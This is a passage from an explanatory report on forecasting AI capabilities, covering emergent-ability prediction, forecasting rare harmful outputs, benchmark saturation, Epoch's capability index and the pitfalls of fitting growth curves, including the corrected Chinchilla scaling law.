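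They fitted this function to 47 weaker models, which had used no more training compute than Meta's Llama-2-7B, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They used four tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, and set a lower compute cut-off for the two arithmetic tasks. The forecasts were accurate about where performance would rise from near chance to high accuracy, and had a much smaller mean squared error than forecasts from computing power alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts were still accurate, even though one of these models, Llama 3.1-405B, had 58 times as many parameters as Llama-2-7B.

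This test does not directly show how much warning time the method would give. The method needs some models that already perform slightly above chance, and it takes the stronger model's own scores on simple benchmarks as input. For example, Ruan's team used GPT-4's results on ordinary tests to predict how well it would act as an agent. Such a prediction can replace expensive testing of a finished model, but a forecast made before training would first have to predict the benchmark scores.

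Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every available model performs at about chance. They described emergence with a bent line:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

A model's score stays at the chance level, B, until its pretraining loss, L, falls to E, the loss at which the ability appears. The score then improves with slope A as the loss falls further. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples of the task, raises E, so the ability appears in a weaker model. More examples raise E further. Snell's team fine-tuned snapshots of a three-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the constants k, α and C in E = k·(log D)^α + C. They then used the fitted formula to extrapolate E to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

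They checked the predictions against existing models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which already scored above chance. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. They then removed the more advanced snapshots to see how early the method would have worked.

| Task | Lead in computing power | Lead at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
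| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

A prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, which is a loose limit. On Hoffmann's curve at 10^23 calculations, an error of that size corresponds to a 6- to 12-fold difference in computing power, more than any lead in the table. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. The team also forecast that if Meta had made its Llama 2 models larger with the same data, they would have begun to solve the difficult APPS programming problems at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but nobody could check this.

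The date of a crossing also depends on who is using the model, because anyone who can fine-tune it may get the ability before ordinary users do. To test for an ability by fine-tuning, an evaluator has to know which task to worry about and have examples of it, often a few hundred, so this method misses abilities that nobody has thought of.

A rare behaviour can also appear suddenly because more people use a model, without any change in the model itself. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 50,000, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of revealing it, but a million queries would produce about 20 such answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for warning in the probabilities behind the answers. They estimated how likely each query was to produce the behaviour, even if the model had not yet produced it, and found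 that the worst probability among n queries, q, roughly follows

−ln q ∝ n^(−c)

where c is a positive constant. To take an invented case, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries has a 0.2% chance and the worst of 100,000 has a 1.7% chance.

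Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten worst queries in samples of 100 to 1,000 and used it to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about making dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. In another test, they forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful, extrapolating to 500,000 queries.

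This kind of warning is unusually useful because a developer can get it in time to delay the release. But the forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Attackers change their queries when they fail, and the team did not test how well the method works in that case.

These successes come from tasks that researchers chose, so they don't show how often a forecaster can expect a regular trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. Performance on the others got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

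A trend in one study may also fail to appear in another. Lourie's team compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three scaled differently between the groups. CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other. The groups used different network designs and question formats, and one gave fewer answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data seemed better.

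The 39% figure may undercount predictable abilities, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it closely followed a simple curve. A sudden rise could still fit the sigmoid that Ruan's team used. Lourie and colleagues also relied on existing data, and some of the disorder came from noise or from a narrow range of models. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend because the models had similar losses, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.

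*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as a challenge. Another source of error, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, is that post-training often brings out a model's latent abilities. Two models with similar pretraining compute can therefore perform very differently, and a forecast based on the first version of a model may miss what a later version can do.

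## What does a benchmark's climb to its ceiling say about the pace of progress?

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow near the top even if the underlying ability keeps improving at the same rate. Likewise, a rapid rise in the middle of the range does not show that progress has sped up. The climb shows how long AI systems took to pass through the test's range of difficulty, and that time depends on the test as well as on AI.

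If ability rises steadily, so do the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. In this table they rise by 0.475 a month, about as fast as on a real benchmark discussed below.

| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain since last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.85 | 5.5% | – |
| 3 | −1.43 | 19.4% | 14 points |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 31 points |
| 9 | 1.43 | 80.6% | 31 points |
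| 12 | 2.85 | 94.5% | 14 points |
| 15 | 4.28 | 98.6% | 4 points |

The gains in percentage points doubled and then shrank sharply, although ability improved by the same amount every three months. Near the ceiling, the share of wrong answers is a better measure of progress. It fell from 19.4% to 5.5% and then to 1.4% over the last six months, a cut of about three-quarters each time. A flattening score near the ceiling is therefore not evidence of a slowdown, although a real one can happen there too.

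### Two climbs

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which take specialists several days. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 97.6%, and OpenAI described the test as saturated in its paper *GPT-6 Astra*. The log-odds of the score rose from −2.9 to 3.7, or 6.6 units in 14 months. At that pace, going from 10% to 90%, which is 4.4 units, takes about nine months.

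This estimate rests on very few problems. The final version had 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it missed one. If it had missed two, the estimate would be ten months. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100%, where the log-odds are infinite and can no longer measure progress.

Epoch AI also revised the test during the climb. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The June revision corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same.

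If correct solutions could not score on any of those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. The launch score of 5% was then 8% of the achievable score, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes ten months instead of nine. The revision matters more in the middle of the climb. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38% on the old version, and Digital Applied gives Claude Fable 5 roughly 88% on the new one. If the 38% was 61% of the achievable score, only 1.5 units of the 2.5-unit gap between these scores came from better performance, and the revision produced the rest.

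Because of the errors, observers may have had less warning. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. Epoch AI had also changed the testing conditions in November 2025, giving models ten times as many tokens per problem because they kept running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

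Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, have risen more slowly. The best score in the paper that introduced it in early 2025 was 8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026. That is a rise of 3.5 log-odds units in about 22 months, and at that pace going from 10% to 90% takes 28 months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the best early score as 13.4%, which would lengthen the time from 10% to 90% to 33 months. Part of the rise may come from tools, which can raise scores.

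The log-odds therefore rose about three times as fast on Tier 4 as on Humanity's Last Exam, although both tests tracked the best models of roughly the same period. One reason may be that the questions vary more in difficulty on one test than on the other. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability. A test with more varied questions covers a wider range, but has few questions at each level and gives noisier results. A fast climb can mean fast progress, questions of similar difficulty, or both.

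### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to the ceiling and its results no longer reliably separate them. If the top models are bunched together well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise scores again.

The study measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. A result near 1 means the gap is within the noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those written by experts were less likely. Keeping the questions private made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

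The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, their saturation index is 0.93, which they class as very high. Counting all 400 questions would lower the index to 0.24, which is low. When they counted every question on every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes, but their order hardly changed.

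Wrong answer keys lower a benchmark's ceiling. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam benchmark mentioned earlier, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's models went from 88.7% (GPT-4o, in 2024) to 90.2% (GPT-4.1, a year later). That is a rise of 0.16 units in log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 0.39, about two and a half times as much, if it is 93.5%. People who overlook label errors can therefore conclude that AI progress has levelled off when scores are only nearing the test's lowered ceiling.

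A ceiling can also reflect the limits of current models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much of the benchmark those models could solve with repeated attempts. By June 2026, two models had scored about 87% on the corrected version of the easier tiers, according to Digital Applied.

Benchmarks seem to be saturating sooner, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. MMLU came out in 2020, and Lee finds frontier models clustered between 88% and 93% from 2024, about four years later. On the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted about two years from the end of 2023. Tier 4 lasted 14 months. The podcast's host says benchmarks usually last months, and very good ones a year or two.

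Older benchmarks are more often saturated, but they have also had more time to become so, so this finding does not settle the question. Definitions of saturation also differ. Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI* describes a well-known 2021 chart in which a benchmark counted as saturated once AI systems surpassed human performance, whereas Akhtar and colleagues do not use human scores.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

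A single benchmark covers only part of the range of ability, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses the same formula as Ho and colleagues' scale: score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is ability, D is difficulty and α is slope.

The difficulty of two tests can be compared when the same model has taken both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. Model A is then two units above the old test's difficulty and two units below the new one's, so the new test is four units harder. If model B scores 50% on the new test, it is four units above the old test's difficulty and should score 98% there, even if nobody has given it that test. The real calculation covers all models and benchmarks at once and also estimates the slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by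 setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of uncertainty relative to those two.

The index can follow progress for longer than any single test lasts. Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores, so a forecaster can extrapolate the index to estimate when a typical frontier model will reach, say, 80% on a particular test. The more steeply a test's scores rise with the index, the sooner the test stops being useful. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. At that pace, the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 28 months on WeirdML and 11 on ARC-AGI.

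The index is less reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests because few models have done well on them yet. A threshold on such a test may then look further away than it is, which is a dangerous error for a warning system.

### Does the line describe AI or the scale?

Progress looks roughly like a straight line on both this index and Ho's original version. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index score.

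Critics object that the size of each interval comes from the link function σ, which turns differences in ability into scores. Benchmark results may show that one model is better than another, but the distance between them depends on the function that the statistician chose. To see this, define a new measure of ability, K = e^C. The formula becomes

score = σ(α(ln K − D))

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every test. If C rises by 0.55 a year, Ho's estimate for the frontier, it follows a straight line, while K grows exponentially by 73% a year. No benchmark result could favour one description over the other.

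When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation holds, linear progress of 15 points a year on the index corresponds to the time horizon growing eightfold each year.

The data do not even settle the choice between simple link functions. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted left-out scores about as well as the logistic S-curve. If the best score on a test goes from 75% to 85% to 95% in successive years, the straight line implies that ability rose by equal steps, while the S-curve implies that it accelerated, with the second step almost twice as large as the first. The choice should matter less over a long trend, because frontier models usually score in the middle of the range on some test, where the S-curve is nearly straight. But adding more tests does not answer the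 objection based on K.

It is still possible to ask which conclusions hold however someone stretches or squeezes the axis, provided that better models stay above worse ones.

| Conclusion | Survives any such change? |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Yes |
| A developer matched the leader's level seven months later | Yes |
| The frontier has not moved for a year | Yes |
| AI crossed a threshold defined by a concrete task on a given date | Yes |
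| Progress is linear or exponential | No |
| Progress has sped up or slowed down | No |
| One release was a bigger advance than another | No |

So the objection defeats many popular claims about the shape of progress, but not the idea of warning time, which is a difference between two dates. For instance, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean. The date on which a proof is accepted doesn't depend on the scale used to plot progress.

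Such a threshold has to specify the test conditions, because they can affect the score as much as the choice of model does. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the conjectures and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved by 29 October, by anyone and with any budget. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. The difference is 6.4 units of log-odds, almost as much as the whole climb on Tier 4.

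Unlike the date of a past crossing, the forecast date of a future one depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose an index rises from 130 to 150 in a year, and the threshold is 170. If the index keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches the threshold in one more year. Suppose also that the time horizon is one hour at an index of 130 and doubles with every five points. The horizon then rose from one hour to 16 over the same year, and the threshold is 256 hours. If the horizon keeps rising in a straight line, it gains 15 hours a year and takes another 16 years to reach the threshold.

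Forecasters therefore have to choose an axis, and they can justify the choice by showing that trends on it have predicted later results, without showing that it measures capability itself. Ho's straight line passed one such test, slightly underestimating results over a single year. That supports using the axis for short forecasts, but not the claim that intelligence grows linearly.

### Which tests go in

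Changing the axis doesn't alter the order of models, but using different tests may. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, while Claude led by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model that saturated Tier 4 came last on Humanity's Last Exam among the models in OpenAI's comparison.

The overall trend is less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the frontier's pace mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Test makers tend to choose tasks that separate current models, and many tasks are in fields where computers can check answers. This selection also limits what we can conclude from the acceleration in the index, since Epoch AI found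 it mainly in mathematics and programming, which developers had deliberately targeted.

Developers can also train towards the tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to training data that probably includes many of the test datasets. A score inflated in this way crosses a threshold before the model has the matching ability, which produces a false alarm. If that happens often, people may start to ignore real alarms.

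Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison would miss any training that improved scores on both groups.

FrontierMath allows a more direct check for training on test problems, because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems Epoch AI had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what training on the accessible problems would produce. Results on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, are more concerning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but noze reports that it scored 39% on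 a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have known the old vulnerabilities from its training data, though the new version may also be harder.

### Between one test and the next

When a test saturates, forecasters need a harder one on which models score in the middle of the range. Epoch AI announced a successor to Tier 4 in time, introducing FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. But the best model then scored near 100% on Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, so neither test could show much about the pace of progress between their levels of difficulty. A score of zero on 68 problems is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and measuring a trend takes several scores well above that.

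The faster scores on a test rise, the earlier work on its successor has to begin. Suppose a new test takes six months to build and has to be ready when the best score on the old one reaches 90%. At Tier 4's pace, the builders have to start when the score is only 34%. If they wait until it reaches 50%, they finish about six weeks late. At the pace of Humanity's Last Exam, they can wait until 78%.

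Replacements for saturated benchmarks are also becoming harder to build. Burnham argues in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) that benchmark designers can no longer rely on short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts do better than AI models. New tests have to give up at least one of these features, which makes them slower and more expensive to build.

In the podcast, Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski are more optimistic that new benchmarks can keep up with models. Different people can write tasks at the same time, and Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his speed. Burnham suggests publishing a few hard tasks early to see whether models can already do them. Even so, models had mastered many of the early tasks in Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, before it was released. He had designed it to be very hard, with models rebuilding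 existing programs without seeing their code.

The ECI cannot close this gap by itself. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that saturated almost every test would have no index value. Burnham points out that even a test saturated on release is useful, because people learn what AI can already do. But if the test was meant to detect a dangerous ability, people learn of that ability only after a model has crossed the threshold.

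## How do fitting choices change the apparent shape?

The same measurements can look like an exponential, a sigmoid about to flatten, or an accelerating curve, depending on how an analyst fits them. Besides the vertical axis, the analyst must choose a formula, a way of counting errors, a starting date, and which AI models to include. Each choice can move a forecast by months or years, even if every resulting curve passes close to the data. The most serious difficulty is that early data from a sigmoid contain almost no information about its ceiling.

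### Why early data hide the ceiling

Far below its ceiling L, a logistic curve is almost an exponential:

y ≈ L·e^(−k·t0)·e^(kt)

The early part of a sigmoid is close to an exponential with growth rate k and starting level A = L·e^(−k·t0), where L is the ceiling and t0 is the inflection point. Early data determine k and A but not L, because doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later gives the same A. Only the small gap between the sigmoid and the exponential depends on the ceiling, and noise can easily hide it.

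The table shows five invented measurements, taken every six months, and three curves fitted to them.

| Month | Measured | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 36 | – | 48 | 69 | 73 |
| 48 | – | 81 | 237 | 301 |
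| 60 | – | 95 | 565 | 1,250 |

All three curves are within 2% of every measurement. The two sigmoids' growth rates differ by only about 5%, but one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. If the threshold is 150, the exponential gives 18 months of warning from the last measurement, the sigmoid with the higher ceiling gives 19, and the other sigmoid never reaches the threshold.

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty in logistic fits by making about 35,000 of them to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb for data that cover at least half of the curve with errors below 10% per point. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) returns to the simulations that covered only the first fifth. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) covers still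 earlier stages, using 10,000 simulations at each stage, with 50 yearly measurements and noise of roughly 10% at the low end.

| Share of the curve observed | What happens to the fitted ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half of all fits give 20% to 55% of the true ceiling | Wagenvoort |
| 20% | A 10% lower growth rate can go with a doubled ceiling | Debecker and Modis |
| 30–40% | Fits stop being systematically too low | Wagenvoort |
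| 50% | The error is below 20%, with 90% confidence | Modis |

Early fits are therefore biased as well as uncertain. At the 5% stage, the true inflection point was ten years away, but the median fit put it seven years away and the ceiling at 40% of its true height. The fitted growth rate was about right. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports the same bias from more than two decades of practice. Modis compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

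This bias is dangerous for warning time because an analyst who fits a sigmoid to early data will tend to expect a plateau too soon. Wagenvoort corrects for it by simulating data with the estimated growth rate and noise, measuring how much fits to the simulated data underestimate the ceiling, and scaling up the original estimate. This removes most of the bias when the noise behaves as assumed, but only half of the corrected fits fall within about 60% to 125% of the true ceiling. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) finds that a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many points at one end, so measuring more often is of limited help. All these results assume a fixed ceiling, but a change of training method can move it.

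### Raw values or logarithms

Most fitting programs minimize the total squared error. Suppose a measure doubles every six months, from 1 to 1,024 over five years, and a curve misses each of the 11 points by 10%. In raw values, the last point contributes 75% of the total squared error and the last two contribute 94%, so the fit depends mostly on the last few points. If the curve is fitted to the logarithms of the values instead, a 10% miss counts the same at every point.

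If the last measurement is 700 instead of 1,024, an exponential fitted to the logarithms has a doubling time of 6.2 months instead of six. An exponential fitted to the raw values has a doubling time of about eight months, so one disappointing model can look like a general slowdown.

Plotting raw values can also make a sigmoid look like an exponential. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, up to its inflection point at x = 0, against the exponential 0.51·e^(0.69x). The two curves never differ by more than 0.02. But at x = −3, where the logistic is at 0.05, the exponential is 36% higher, so an analyst with accurate early measurements could tell them apart by comparing logarithms.

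Fitting to logarithms is better if errors grow in proportion to the measure, and fitting to raw values is better if errors are about the same size at every level. The wrong choice can make the fitted ceiling very inaccurate. When Wagenvoort fitted curves to raw values with roughly proportional errors, the middle half of the fitted ceilings at the 5% stage ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. Ranking a curve fitted to logarithms against one fitted to raw values is also unfair. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, where they compare a sigmoid with an exponential for time horizons.

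### Starting dates and frontier models

Suppose a measure doubled every eight months for four years, then every four months for the next two. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the measure over all six years gives a doubling time of 6.4 months. A fit that starts a year before the change gives 4.6 months, and one that starts at the change gives four. Depending on the fit, a threshold ten doublings away is 64, 46 or 40 months off.

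Starting the fit later makes it more responsive to a recent change but leaves it less data. With evenly spaced measurements, cutting the data from six years to two makes the estimated growth rate about five times as uncertain. An analyst who tries several starting dates and publishes the most striking result makes it look more certain than it is.

The choice of models matters just as much. In an invented example, the best model scores 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years. In each of the last two years, developers also release two cheap models that score a quarter as much as the best one. The frontier doubles every year, but a trend line fitted to all eight models doubles only every two years. The frontier is the right series for predicting when any model will cross a threshold, while the wider set better reflects what most users have.

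Frontier data have their own bias, because the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Suppose measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the number of models tested each year rises from one to ten. The best result then rises about 1.9-fold on average, even if no model is any better than before. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress if each release counts as a separate point. To check for such effects, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways:

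- only models that set a new record
- the main numbered releases of three large developers
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between records

Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

### Breaks and close fits

A one-off jump can look like faster growth if the analyst fits a single line through it. For example, a measure might double every six months but also jump an extra eightfold between the fifth and sixth of ten measurements taken six months apart. One line through all ten gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, which is faster than the measure grew before or after the jump. If the six-month doubling continues, the line's forecast for five years after the last measurement will be 34 times too high.

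An analyst who can put a break anywhere will usually find a place where it improves the fit, even if the pace never changed. One safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. Epoch AI uses it to choose between a straight line and a line with a break. With 15 data points, a break that adds two parameters has to reduce the total squared error by about 30% for the criterion to favor it.

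R² helps little with this choice. It is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and almost any rising curve accounts for most of it when the data are rising. The misleading single line through the jump has an R² of 0.97 on a logarithmic scale. A straight line fitted to the parabola y = x², from zero upwards, has an R² of about 0.94. The three curves in the first table all exceed 0.999, although their forecasts for month 60 range from 95 to 1,250.

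In real data too, a high R² doesn't show which function is right or how accurate it will be beyond the fitted range. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten different functions to epidemics of a sugarcane disease, and all ten had an R² above 0.95. *Skaling* (2026) tested a Chinchilla-style scaling law on several collections of training runs. In two cases with an R² above 0.99, errors far beyond the fitted range were larger than those within it, by a factor of about three in one case and about six in the other.

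### Correcting the Chinchilla scaling law

Errors can also come from the fitting program. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues re-examined the formula Hoffmann's team published for training loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

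| Parameter | Hoffmann's fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A (model size) | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B (data) | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped before it found the best values. The team confirmed the mistake. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

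One clue was that the published results were too precise. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast model size should grow with computing power. Besiroglu's team calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500.

The error affected both the advice and the forecasts people could draw from the formula. For a model trained with as much computing power as Chinchilla, the original fit implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the corrected one implies about 20. Anyone who followed the original fit would have built a model about half the ideal size. Hoffmann's team avoided this because its two other methods had given a ratio of about 20, which it used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concluded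 that the team's practical guidance was sound.

On the corrected curve, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much computing power, instead of 91 times on the published curve. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that takes 2.4 years instead of 2.8. But the corrected curve also has a higher floor. A loss of 1.80 takes about 160 times Chinchilla's computing power on the published curve, or roughly three years of growth, but it is just below the corrected floor, so no amount of computing power is enough. The floor's standard error of 0.03 leaves some chance that a loss of 1.80 is attainable, though only with an enormous amount of computing power.

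Some ambiguity remains even with a better fitting program. *Ambiguous Fits* describes two curves whose fitting errors are both within 1% of the minimum. When the curves are extended to 300 times the computing power of the largest training run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differ 75-fold, which is a gap of 2.7 years if computing power grows fivefold a year. On four real sets of training runs, the estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's differed by factors of 14 to 146. The paper recommends reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits, which its search method can calculate. The early end of that range matters most for warning time.

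### Tests on later data

Analysts can test a curve more fairly by checking whether it predicts data they did not use to fit it. In the first table, the three curves are almost identical up to month 24. For month 30, the sigmoid with the lower ceiling predicts 30, the sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 predicts 35, and the exponential predicts 36. One more measurement, accurate to 5%, could count strongly against the lower ceiling or against the other two curves, but it could not distinguish those two from each other.

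An analyst can run such tests on past data with an expanding window. Epoch AI started with the earliest part of each series, enough to give every curve at least four or five points. It fitted eight candidate curves to that part and recorded how far each one missed the later results. It then added the next observation, fitted all the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the lowest average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI chose that period in advance, so it could not pick one that favoured a particular curve.

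It also checked whether the ranking depended on a few results. It dropped one observation at a time and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations, a curve is kept if it beats the winner even once.

The windows in these tests overlap, so a single surprising model can affect many of the errors. Accurate forecasts six months ahead are weak evidence that forecasts three years ahead will be accurate. And if a series has not yet begun to bend, an exponential can forecast best in every window even though the series will later level off.

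When several curves survive, averaging their forecasts is safer than choosing one. Suppose three curves predict that a threshold is 12, 18 and 36 months away, for an average of 22. If the true answer is 20, the average is off by two months, while the separate forecasts are off by eight, two and 16. The general rule for squared errors is

error² of the average = average error² − spread of the forecasts

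The spread, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, is 104 here. Whatever the true date is, the squared error of the mean forecast is 104 lower than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. The best single curve may do better, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Averaging does not correct an error that all the curves share, such as leaving out a coming jump.

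If one of the curves never reaches the threshold, there is no average date, so the analyst has to average probabilities. With equal weights on the three curves in the first table, the chance of reaching 150 within 20 months is two in three. The lower sigmoid fits the past slightly better than the other two, and an analyst who chose it alone for that reason would put the chance at zero.

### Reading a progress chart

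- **Ceiling:** If the curve is a sigmoid, check how much of it the data cover. Below about half, treat the ceiling as a guess.
- **Errors:** Find out whether the analyst fitted raw values or logarithms, and whether rival curves had the same treatment.
- **Dates:** Move the starting date by a year in each direction, then remove the latest model. A robust trend should change little.
- **Models:** Check whether the points are records, main releases or all models, and whether the number of models tested has grown.
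- **Breaks:** Look for a jump that a single line has smoothed over, and ask what else supports any break in the line.
- **Evidence:** Ignore R² and look for predictions of later data, made at least as far ahead as the forecast in question.
- **Range:** Ask for the dates that other well-fitting curves give, and plan around the early ones if being late would be costly.

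## Are AI time horizons growing exponentially, faster or more slowly?

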